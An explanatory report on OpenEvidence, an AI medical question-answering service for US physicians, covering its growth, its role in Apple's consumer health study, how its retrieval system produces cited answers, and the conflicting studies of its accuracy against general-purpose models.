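# OpenEvidence's move from physician tool to consumer health answers through the Apple study

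## OpenEvidence and the study Apple opened in November 2026

OpenEvidence is an American company that runs a medical question-and-answer service for doctors. A doctor types a question in ordinary language and within seconds gets a written summary with links to the journal articles and guidelines behind it. On 15 November 2026 Apple opened the Apple Health AI Usage Study (the Apple study). In the study, up to 200,000 US adults can put their own health questions to an iPhone app that Apple designed and that runs on OpenEvidence's technology. Participants need no medical training, although OpenEvidence had until then built its service and access rules around people who have it.

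Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, founded OpenEvidence in 2022, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish business report that draws on the Financial Times. Contrary Research puts the founding in 2021 and names a co-founder, Zachary Ziegler, who had been studying for a doctorate in machine learning at Harvard. Nadler had already built Kensho, which used AI to analyse financial data, and sold it to S&P Global in 2018. OpenEvidence entered a start-up programme of the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, in March 2023. Mayo is also an investor but does not control the product.

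The service uses a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers by predicting what comes next. On its own, such a model can write a fluent sentence about a drug dose that is not based on any document and may be false.

Retrieval is a search that runs before the model writes its answer. The system finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model with the question. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* uses the usual name for combining retrieval with writing, retrieval-augmented generation.

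A grounded answer is written from those retrieved passages and linked to them so that a reader can check it, but a link does not guarantee that the article supports the sentence. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), Jack Lindeman, an OpenEvidence executive, described the product as a search that finds the guidelines, papers and reviews, to which the company then adds "a layer of conversational fluency."

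### What clinicians use it for

One night in the summer of 2025, Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, had a patient whose symptoms were hard to explain. The resident and two medical students working with him turned to OpenEvidence almost immediately, he told The New York Times in an article carried by the Miami Herald as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). When a doctor enters a patient's symptoms, the service lists the most likely diagnoses, then those that would be dangerous to miss, each with links to research.

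Much of the use is more routine. Sanjana Vig, an anesthesiologist, told Healthcare Brew that she uses OpenEvidence when a patient has a disease or takes a medication she seldom sees, and to keep up with changes in cardiac protocols. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, uses it for simple lookups such as a drug dose. He takes tricky cases to a general-purpose large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, as he explained in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, started with factual questions but now treats the app as "a consultant, a thought partner".

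The questions physicians ask fit these accounts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) draws on a sample of the more than one million questions that physicians submit each day. In its final set of 620 questions, the most common theme was drugs and their harms, followed by how to examine and manage a patient, then diagnosis and prognosis. Anupam Jena, a Harvard physician and co-author of the paper, is also studying 90 million OpenEvidence queries submitted since 2024. He told NBC News that 60% of searches concern clinical decisions, typically the right treatment for a patient with a particular condition and other illnesses (NBC's report is quoted at length in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*).

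OpenEvidence has also taken on a good deal of doctors' paperwork. Since December 2024 it has drafted prior authorization letters, in which a doctor asks an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment, and run more than 50 standard clinical calculators. *OpenEvidence Assessment* (Paragi, 2026), a review for doctors in Louisiana, lists later additions: a tool that transcribes the appointment and drafts the note (August 2025), a phone and messaging service for reaching patients (February 2026) and suggestions for billing codes (March 2026). By the spring of 2026 a doctor could look up a treatment, write up the visit, code it for billing and phone the patient without leaving OpenEvidence.

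### Who may use it, and how many do

Full access to OpenEvidence requires proof of profession. US clinicians register with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that identifies health professionals in the American billing system, and the company checks their identity against other records such as state medical licences. Medical students can register with proof of enrolment. Clinicians in the United Kingdom and the European Union cannot use OpenEvidence under its current terms, according to *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026), a review by iatroX, a competitor. Stenlund reported in October 2026 that the company had withdrawn from both markets.

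OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and makes money from advertisers, many of them drug companies, whose ads appear during the five seconds or so that a doctor waits for an answer. Because hospitals didn't need to buy the app, doctors could adopt it without asking their employers, and many did. Some hospitals have since adopted it too. Mount Sinai announced in March 2026 that it would link to OpenEvidence from its electronic patient records without giving the company access to the patient data in them.

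Press reports commonly say that about two thirds of US physicians use OpenEvidence. The number comes from the company, whose representatives told NBC News that roughly 650,000 US doctors "actively use" the service and that 65% of US doctors had used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. The reports that repeat the figure do not define how much use counts as active, but the mention of April suggests a count of doctors who opened the service at least once that month.

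The company's claims about daily use are harder to reconcile. In April 2026, Paragi repeated a company figure of more than 40% of physicians a day and noted that no published method explains how "daily use" was defined or sampled. A company release from March, carried in MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone*, put daily use at a majority of practicing physicians, as did the company description in a press release from NewYork-Presbyterian, a New York hospital group. By July OpenEvidence was writing of "hundreds of thousands" of verified clinicians a day, which could be far fewer. If 650,000 doctors are 65% of the profession, the profession numbers one million and a majority is more than 500,000. The March release reported one million consultations in a single day, so those doctors would have averaged fewer than two each, even if nurses, students and the 1.2 million users the company counts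 abroad had none. The majority claim is therefore possible, but it leaves little room for repeat consultations or other users.

Outside surveys have found lower numbers. Offcall, a career information service for doctors, polled 1,000 physicians across 106 specialties in October 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach*. The New York Times reported from that survey that 45% of them used OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT. Paragi interprets the 45% as OpenEvidence's share of all the AI use the doctors reported, rather than the share of doctors who used it. Even if the Times is right, the figure is 20 percentage points below the company's. Growth in use may explain some of the gap, because the company says question volume nearly doubled in the six months to May 2026.

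The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,700 physicians in January and February 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents used some AI at work, but only 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care. That category is the closest match to OpenEvidence's main function, and it also covers every competing product. The 39% figure is hard to reconcile with more than 40% of doctors using OpenEvidence every day, unless many of them classed their lookups under another heading.

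Two other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Mount Sinai's executives learned in a meeting with OpenEvidence's leaders that a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors used the service regularly. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians that put OpenEvidence at 36% and ChatGPT at 83%, but the survey covered seven countries, four of which OpenEvidence's terms now exclude. In the United States, probably between two fifths and two thirds of doctors use the service at least occasionally, though the upper estimate relies on the company's own claims.

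### The announcement in Las Vegas

Apple presented the study on Sunday 15 November 2026 at HLTH, a health industry conference in Las Vegas. OpenEvidence provides the underlying clinical AI, as Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reported from the conference, and Apple provides the study app and the research built around it. Participants ask everyday health questions, read answers in plain language with links to peer-reviewed sources, and can choose to share health data from their phones. Apple describes the study as research into trust, comprehension and what people do after reading an answer, and notes in its announcement that the app is not meant to diagnose or treat any condition. Apple has not announced a consumer product, but it has not ruled one out. One stated aim is to inform the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry", and Parduhn (2026), in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational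 health AI study and app*, noted that Apple could use the findings in product development.

### What patients could get from OpenEvidence before

In the autumn of 2025, a year before the launch, OpenEvidence's chief medical officer, Travis Zack, told Healthcare Brew why patients could not use the product. "This is for healthcare professionals," he said. He worried about "disintermediation", meaning that patients would go around their doctors, and said the company did not want to contribute to it. He thought diagnosis and treatment belonged between a physician and a patient. The company's App Store listing from the same year included the words "NPI Required".

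In practice, OpenEvidence was not entirely closed to the public. UMass Chan Medical School's *OpenEvidence*, a library guide, describes a service that anyone could try, with a limit on questions and follow-ups for people without an account. But Mayo Clinic's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?* says that nobody can search without an account. The rule may have changed between the writing of the two pages. The company's terms fit the UMass Chan description better. OpenEvidence (2025) required registration for access to "all of the Services", which leaves room for some use without it. The terms also say that any consumer "who chooses to access the professional-level information" should not treat it as medical advice and should consult a physician. The company evidently expected some patients to use the service, but it had not built anything for them.

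Patients also received OpenEvidence's text through their doctors. In December 2024 OpenEvidence began offering to draft patient handouts and suggested that doctors try a request beginning "Write home care instructions for a patient who". A patient could therefore leave a clinic with a page that the system had drafted, perhaps without knowing it. The later phone service and the tool for matching patients to clinical trials also reached patients through clinicians, who controlled their use. Even a company web address beginning with "patients" led to the clinician product, which was free for verified US professionals.

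A clinician who knows the patient can correct a handout before anyone acts on it. In the Apple study, the answer goes directly to the person who asked, which is new for OpenEvidence. The move to consumers is still limited. OpenEvidence supplies the technology for a study in Apple's research app, with a cap on the number of volunteers, and has not opened its own app to the public. What happens after the study is undecided.

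### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (2021 in some accounts) | Daniel Nadler founds OpenEvidence | Stenlund; Contrary Research |
| 28 March 2023 | The company announces its place in the Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate programme | OpenEvidence |
| 14 July 2023 | It announces a score above 90% on the US medical licensing examination | OpenEvidence |
| 20 August 2024 | Apps for iPhone and Android come out | OpenEvidence |
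| 10 December 2024 | Version 2.0 adds patient handouts and insurance letters | OpenEvidence |
| 19 February 2025 | The publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine signs a content agreement | OpenEvidence |
| 5 June 2025 | The JAMA Network, publisher of the American Medical Association's journals, signs another | OpenEvidence |
| August 2025 | The company launches Visits, which drafts notes during appointments | Paragi |
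| February 2026 | Doctor Dialer lets clinicians call and message patients | Paragi |
| 10 March 2026 | The company counts one million consultations in a day | Paragi |
| By October 2026 | OpenEvidence has withdrawn from the EU and the UK | Stenlund |
| 15 November 2026 | Apple opens the Apple study | Landi |

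## How OpenEvidence turns a medical question into a cited answer

OpenEvidence interprets the question, searches the literature, ranks the passages it finds, writes a text from the best of them and attaches citations. Apple then rewords the text for the lay users of the study app, but the medical content depends on OpenEvidence's five steps.

OpenEvidence keeps much of the design secret. Nadler gave one of the fuller accounts in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a 2025 interview published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. He described about half a dozen models that hand tasks to one another. Most are small and do a single job, such as retrieval or ranking, and none is connected to the public internet. He regards the search as the valuable part. Aguilar (2025) reported in *OpenEvidence's new JAMA deal & Medicare's DC tech party* that he compared it to the coloured stickers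 a student puts in a textbook before an open-book exam. He gave few other details, so outsiders' descriptions of the individual steps rely mostly on how retrieval systems usually work.

### An example: choosing an anticoagulant

An invented patient makes the steps easier to follow. She is 78, weighs 68 kilograms and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke, so her doctor wants to prescribe an anticoagulant, which slows clotting but also makes bleeding more likely. Her kidneys are failing. Her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast they filter blood, is 19 millilitres per minute, about a fifth of a healthy young adult's.

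The older choice is warfarin, which requires regular blood tests. Newer drugs don't, but the kidneys remove part of each dose, and if the drug stays in the body too long, it can cause bleeding. The kidneys clear about a quarter of apixaban and about four fifths of dabigatran, so apixaban is the more natural candidate here. The doctor types, "Best anticoagulant for AF, 78F, CrCl 19?"

### Interpreting the question

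The first step turns that line into one or more searches. A typical system spells out the abbreviations, adds related terms such as "chronic kidney disease", and may search separately for the choice of drug and the dose.

The line the doctor typed omits the patient's age and weight, so it isn't enough to determine the dose. US prescribing information halves the usual dose of apixaban, from 5 to 2.5 milligrams twice a day, for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre. This patient's creatinine is 2.6, but she is too young and too heavy to meet the other two conditions, so she should get the full dose.

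A system can get missing facts from the user or from the patient's record, and OpenEvidence now does some of both. One of its newer models often prompts the user for more detail. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, the service is to run inside Epic, its records software, and show answers alongside patient information, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

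The worst error at this stage would be to drop the patient's kidney value. A search that covers only anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation finds excellent papers about the average patient, but the advice could be wrong for this patient even if every later step worked perfectly.

### Searching and ranking the literature

Contrary Research puts the number of publications OpenEvidence searches at 35 million. No model could process that much text for each question, so retrieval systems prepare it in advance. They split each document into short passages and convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When someone asks a question, the system computes the question's embedding and finds the passages with the nearest embeddings. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings,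 (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

OpenEvidence uses embeddings. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other firms, lists faster embeddings among the work it did for OpenEvidence. Many systems combine embeddings with keyword search, which is better at matching exact drug names.

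Searching by passage suits medicine because the information a doctor needs is often deep in an article. Nadler's example is a patient with both psoriasis and multiple sclerosis, whose dermatologist needs to know which of two classes of psoriasis drug is safer. The comparison might be on page six of a 30-page article whose title mentions neither the combination of diseases nor the risk.

The search produces a long list of candidate passages, but the right paper may be missing from the collection or present only as an abstract. Splitting a document into passages can also separate a trial's results from the description of the patients it enrolled. Embeddings are poor at capturing small numerical differences, so a passage about patients with a clearance above 25 gets almost the same embedding as one about patients below 25, although the difference is crucial for this patient.

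A ranking model then reduces the candidates to the few passages that the writing model will receive. It takes the question and one passage together and computes a relevance score, which is slower than comparing embeddings but more precise. Designers can also raise the scores of passages from recent papers, respected journals or large trials. Nadler confirmed that OpenEvidence has ranking models but did not confirm how they weigh these factors.

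For the anticoagulant question, four documents should come out near the top:

- the US prescribing information for apixaban, with its dose rule
- the 2023 guideline on atrial fibrillation from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and two other societies
- the ARISTOTLE trial, which Granger, Alexander and colleagues published in The New England Journal of Medicine in 2011 and which compared apixaban with warfarin in 18,201 patients
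- *Apixaban Versus Warfarin in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, in which Stanifer, Pokorney and colleagues (2020) analysed the 269 ARISTOTLE patients with the weakest kidneys

A model that ranks large, famous trials highly could keep ARISTOTLE and drop the small analysis, which is more relevant to the question. It could also rank an old guideline above its replacement, because the two use nearly the same words.

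### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The writing model receives the question, the selected passages and instructions to rely on those passages, and returns a draft. From a good draft, the doctor would learn that warfarin and apixaban are both reasonable for this patient, that few trials included people with kidney function as poor as hers, and that the apixaban dose depends on her weight and creatinine level.

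Nadler told Aguilar that the service often answers with verbatim text from studies. Quoting reduces the risk of distortion, though an accurate sentence can still mislead out of context. When the model paraphrases, it can turn "may be considered" into "is recommended". It can also merge sources that disagree. European prescribing information recommends the lower apixaban dose for anyone with a clearance between 15 and 29, so an answer that mixed European and American documents might recommend half the dose on the US label. Sometimes it is better not to answer, and Contrary Research reports that OpenEvidence declines to when the research is inconclusive.

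Systems attach citations in one of two ways. The writing model may add a passage's number as it produces each sentence, or a separate step may compare the finished sentences with the passages and link each to the closest match. If the model wrote a sentence from its training rather than from a passage, the second method can still link that sentence to a paper that merely resembles it.

Either way, the link comes from a stored record, which largely prevents the invented references that early chatbots were notorious for. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the sources support the sentences that cite them. Paragi writes that OpenEvidence rejects answers without proper sourcing. Software can easily check that every sentence has a link, but checking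 that the linked passage supports the sentence is much harder because it requires a judgement about meaning.

To help doctors with that judgement, OpenEvidence added a feature called "Why Was This Source Cited?" in August 2023. In July 2026 it introduced EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the research behind each answer. OpenEvidence (2026) acknowledged that AI summaries tend to "gloss over differences" between good and weak sources. EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, a method that many guideline writers use to rate how far they can trust a body of evidence. But an answer can still misdescribe a highly graded trial.

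### Training on journals and retrieving from them

ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) described OpenEvidence as "trained on" sources such as medical journals that other AI platforms may lack. Nadler uses the same phrase, which blurs two processes that have different consequences for a reader.

In training, developers run large amounts of text through a model and adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. Afterwards the model keeps these numbers, which were influenced by the articles and everything else in the training text, but not the articles themselves. It may reproduce a fact correctly, but it cannot reliably show where the fact came from. If a guideline changes, the old advice remains in the numbers until the developers retrain the model, and some of it may persist even then.

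Retrieval keeps each article intact, so the company can add a new guideline the day it comes out or remove a retracted paper, and the reader can follow a link to the original.

The publishers' wording mostly suggests that OpenEvidence retrieves their content. NEJM Group, which publishes The New England Journal of Medicine, agreed to provide its content "to inform answers". *NEJM Group → OpenEvidence*, an entry in a database of AI licensing deals, describes the agreement as one for retrieval-augmented generation. Springer Nature, a scientific publisher, describes content that physicians can "retrieve and cite" in *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026).

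Nadler's phrase may still be accurate for the small retrieval and ranking models, which he told Sequoia Capital were trained exclusively on peer-reviewed medical literature. Such training can teach a search model that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" mean the same thing, while the facts in the answer still come from retrieved passages. In Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026), Nadler also described a model that OpenEvidence was training to reason about cancer care with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres that writes treatment guidelines.

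A model trained only on true sentences can still produce a false one by joining half of one to half of another. For example, the European dose of apixaban and the American guideline are both in the peer-reviewed literature, but a recommendation that mixes them may not be. Nadler therefore went too far when he argued that the choice of training text meant the models could never produce something absent from that literature. He himself called the choice of text only about half the battle, and the other half was letting doctors check the sources.

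### What the publishers license

OpenEvidence built its early models on material it did not need to license. It used openly licensed papers and documents from the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which, as US government works, have no copyright in the United States. According to Nadler, senior editors at The New England Journal of Medicine then became regular users and approached the company.

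The agreement that followed in February 2025 covers everything NEJM Group has published in five titles since 1990, including multimedia (OpenEvidence, 2025), so answers can include selected figures and tables as well as text. A few months later, the JAMA Network agreed to supply full text and multimedia from its 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. A doctor who asks about a new schizophrenia drug can now see charts from a recent JAMA paper in the answer.

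Wiley's licence added the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, according to Knowledgespeak's *Wiley and OpenEvidence partner to integrate peer-reviewed medical research*. Cochrane reviews pool all the acceptable trials on a question, and guideline writers rely on them heavily.

| Licensor | Date | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Group | February 2025 | All content and multimedia since 1990 from NEJM, NEJM Evidence, NEJM AI, NEJM Catalyst and NEJM Journal Watch | OpenEvidence |
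| JAMA Network | June 2025 | Full text and multimedia from 13 journals | Fierce Healthcare |
| NCCN | November 2025 | Cancer treatment guidelines | Fierce Healthcare |
| Wiley | March 2026 | More than 400 journals and books, plus Cochrane reviews and Cochrane Clinical Answers | Knowledgespeak |
| Springer Nature | 5 August 2026 | Peer-reviewed content, with attribution and links to the original | *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement* |
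| Memorial Sloan Kettering | September 2026 | OncoKB, a database of what genetic changes in a tumour mean for treatment | Fierce Healthcare |

Full text matters because an abstract leaves out much of what a doctor needs. ARISTOTLE's abstract gives the drugs, the number of patients and the results, but only the full article lists the trial's exclusions, including people with a creatinine clearance below 25. A system with only the abstract could not find that the trial excluded patients like the woman in the example.

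Nadler wanted these agreements to make OpenEvidence the only place doctors could search the top journals, just as Disney+ is the only place to stream certain films. That advantage shrank in April 2026, when Abridge (2026), whose software writes up doctors' appointments, announced its own agreements with NEJM Group and the JAMA Network. OpenEvidence is no longer the only AI company with access to the two best-known American journals, though a general-purpose model without such licences may still be limited to abstracts and free articles for much of the literature.

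Publishers gain readers as well as fees. Nadler said the links send tens of millions of visits to journal pages. But OpenEvidence's licences do not give its users subscriptions, so a doctor or lay user who follows a link may find only the abstract. The NEJM and Springer Nature announcements describe use by clinicians but do not mention the public. It is unclear whether the licences cover answers to participants in Apple's study.

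### The models announced in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenEvidence released four models named after figures in the history of medicine. Verified clinicians can use Osler, Sackett and Snow, which differ mainly in how long they search, as TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* explains:

- Osler answers in under five seconds and is the default.
- Sackett takes about 30 seconds, runs more rounds of searching and is more likely to ask for clarification.
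- Snow takes about five minutes and writes a full report. The company recommends it for patients with several interacting illnesses and for questions on which the evidence is unsettled.

A system that searches in rounds uses the results of one search to shape the next. A first search on the anticoagulant question might return ARISTOTLE. After finding the trial's kidney-function limit, the system can search for studies of patients below it. Sackett could also prompt the user for the patient's weight and creatinine level before suggesting a dose. Osler's speed suits a doctor with a patient in the room, but it leaves little time for further searches or questions.

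OpenEvidence states that it holds every model to the same standard of clinical accuracy and that only the time varies. But if another four and a half minutes of searching improves the answer to a hard question, Osler's faster answer is worse. Doctors therefore have to recognise a hard question before they choose a model, and the kidney problem in the example is easy to underestimate because choosing an anticoagulant is so routine.

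Snow replaced DeepConsult, an earlier tool for longer research, and Osler replaced the model that had written the standard answers, according to *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (van Weelie, 2026). Darwin, the fourth model, is OpenEvidence's most capable and got every question right on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Ordinary users cannot use Darwin, but institutions and academic researchers can apply for access, and one early partner is the National Organization for Rare Disorders. OpenEvidence said it restricted access because a model with expert knowledge of virology and genetics could also help someone develop a biological weapon. It plans to move Darwin's abilities into the other three models as it tests the safeguards.

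The company is also building specialist agents, models that each handle one branch of medicine. The oncology agent already incorporates the NCCN's treatment pathways, and Nadler expects agents for genetics, cardiology and neurology to follow. He wants the agents to eventually confer about a patient as a hospital team would. That would help the woman in the example, because a cardiologist and a kidney specialist might weigh her risks differently.

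### Outside models and cloud services

OpenEvidence trains its own models. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, Nadler described six months of work on one that reasons step by step. But companies often say they have trained a model when they have adapted one that another firm released. Nadler told Sequoia Capital that the system consists "largely" of smaller specialised models, so it may also include a large one from another company. He did not name the model that writes the final text.

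OpenEvidence relies on an outside company, Baseten, to run its models across several cloud providers and regions. Baseten adds capacity when demand rises, so OpenEvidence can avoid long contracts for more processors than it normally needs. An answer therefore depends on at least one supplier whose name neither the doctor nor the patient sees.

### Three citations that look sound

The anticoagulant question can produce three bad citations, each with a working link to a genuine document.

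Suppose the answer includes the claim that apixaban prevents more strokes than warfarin in patients with advanced kidney disease, and the citation is to Stanifer and colleagues. They found less bleeding with apixaban, but their 269 patients were too few to settle whether it prevents more strokes. A doctor who opened the abstract would probably see the mismatch within a minute, but the paper's title fits the claim, so one who only glanced at it would take it as confirmation. Few doctors can open every link, as the answers that Lotan and colleagues collected had an average of 33 references per prompt.

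A more subtly misleading answer might cite ARISTOTLE for the claim that patients had fewer strokes and less major bleeding on apixaban than on warfarin. That claim is correct, and it would pass a check of whether the citation supports it. But ARISTOTLE excluded people with kidney function as poor as this patient's, so its results may not apply to her. A cardiologist or kidney specialist might remember the exclusion, but a family doctor probably would not, and reading the abstract would not help. EvidenceGrade might not help either, unless its rating accounts for how much the trial's patients differ from this one, because ARISTOTLE's size and design make it very strong evidence.

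The answer might instead recommend a reduced dose and cite the 2014 American guideline. That guideline allowed doctors to consider reduced doses of the newer drugs in patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, but warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of those doses. Under the 2023 guideline, warfarin or the newer drugs at their labelled doses are reasonable for patients with kidney function in this range. The US label dose for this woman is 5 milligrams of apixaban, so the old advice could leave her on half the dose. The doctor could see from the year in the citation that the advice is old, but not if the system cites a 2025 review article that repeats it.

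A clinician is therefore most likely to notice the outdated guideline, provided the answer cites the guideline itself. A reader can discover the unsupported sentence only by opening the link. The trial with the wrong patients is the hardest to catch, because the sentence and the source are both correct but don't apply to this woman.

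## How accurate OpenEvidence's answers are

Three research teams published comparisons of OpenEvidence and general-purpose models in June and July 2026, and their results conflict. At NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, physicians rated the general-purpose models higher. In a study that OpenEvidence helped run, physicians preferred OpenEvidence. A group led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard found fewer potentially harmful errors in OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools than in general-purpose models, although every system made some.

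### The Nature Medicine comparison

The NYU paper appeared in Nature Medicine on 12 June 2026 as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. Krithik Vishwanath, Anton Alyakin and colleagues tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI service of a reference work for doctors, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, described the questions they used:

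- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA.
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores written answers against physicians' criteria. According to Spichak, a panel of three AI models did the marking.
- 100 real questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians marked each answer.

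For the real questions, the team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
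| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence answered 448 questions correctly and Claude 451, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini's lead of 39 questions is less likely to be. The gap on HealthBench is much wider, at 14 to 25 points. On the doctors' real questions, OpenEvidence scored about a third of a point below the general-purpose models and roughly level with Google's free summary. The general-purpose models also did better on most individual questions, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, so a few terrible answers don't explain OpenEvidence's lower average.

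The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. But in written comments, they often said that OpenEvidence's answers were incomplete or left out information that could affect safety, and they found its text comparatively hard to follow. The paper concluded that the clinical tools were "likely safe for routine use" but no better than general-purpose models.

### OpenEvidence's objections

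OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Nadler's main complaint was that the general-purpose models had already seen the answers. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions can end up in the text that developers use for training, and a model can then score well from memory. OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on such material, he told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

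The journal's reviewers had also doubted the public tests. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, checked the published reviews and found that the NYU team had added the 100 real questions in response. The general-purpose models still came out ahead on those questions, which had never been published, so no model could have memorised the answers. Leaked answers may therefore have inflated some scores, but they cannot explain the whole result.

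OpenEvidence's objection to HealthBench was stronger. The company gave an example in which its answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, added that AI graders tend to reward answers that resemble their own. Feng and colleagues later found this bias when they asked general-purpose models to judge medical answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and a panel of three models ranked the systems differently from physicians. The HealthBench result is probably the least reliable of the three from NYU, even though it shows the largest gap.

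OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the authors had asked for automated access to its system for a competing medical AI at NYU, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. The authors submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before publication, and say they disclosed their interests as the journal requires. A more practical problem is that outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the authors published their marking criteria and some sample questions but not all 100 questions.

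It is also unclear which version of OpenEvidence the team tested, because the company does not publish version numbers. The three general-purpose models all came out after the paper was first submitted, so the team must have tested or retested them during review. If it did not also retest OpenEvidence then, the paper compared newer models with an older version of OpenEvidence.

The NYU team had no automated access to OpenEvidence and typed every question by hand, which may have lowered its scores. In *First, do NOHARM*, the Stanford and Harvard study, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested clinical products both ways. They got lower scores by hand in every case they could compare, though they ran the two sets of tests at different times. Still, doctors also type their questions by hand, so the NYU scores may be closer to what they experience.

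None of the NYU tests scored the quality of sources. A MedQA answer is a single letter, and the physicians who marked the answers to real questions had no category for citations. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that the physicians' marking would favour the more fluent, conversational models. OpenEvidence can fairly say that the study didn't measure a main reason doctors use it, but the reviewers' complaints about omissions are still valid because links don't make an incomplete answer complete.

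### A second comparison, with OpenEvidence's questions

Palmer reported that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. Less than two weeks later, Feng and colleagues had a paper with the opposite result. OpenEvidence supplied questions that physicians had asked on its platform between 7 and 14 June. The researchers compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the NYU team had also tested, and of newer versions of Claude and GPT. For the final set of 620 questions, 149 physicians read pairs of anonymous answers in their own specialty and chose the better one on each of five qualities.

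The main measure is the win difference, (wins − losses) / comparisons. A system would score 100% if physicians preferred it in every comparison and −100% if it lost every comparison.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | 3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% |
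| Source quality | 38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% |
| Ease of checking | 26.2% | 0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% |

Many of the wins were narrow. When the researchers counted only answers that physicians called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 9.6%. OpenEvidence remained ahead among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on a set of HealthBench questions judged by physicians rather than AI models. Longer answers tended to win, which hurt GPT-5.5, but OpenEvidence led in accuracy even when its answer was shorter.

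None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Those who did typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, too little to check many facts. Their ratings of sources are especially weak evidence, because in the main analysis they saw no citations and had to judge the sources from the text. Physicians who rated the same pair also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for ease of checking.

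The choice of questions may explain much of the conflict with the NYU result. NYU took its questions from doctors using GPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from doctors using OpenEvidence, and doctors presumably bring each tool the questions they expect it to answer well. Eric Oermann, the NYU paper's senior author, told Palmer that the NYU doctors' questions were short and those in the Feng study were far longer. Short questions require a system to infer more, which general-purpose models may do better.

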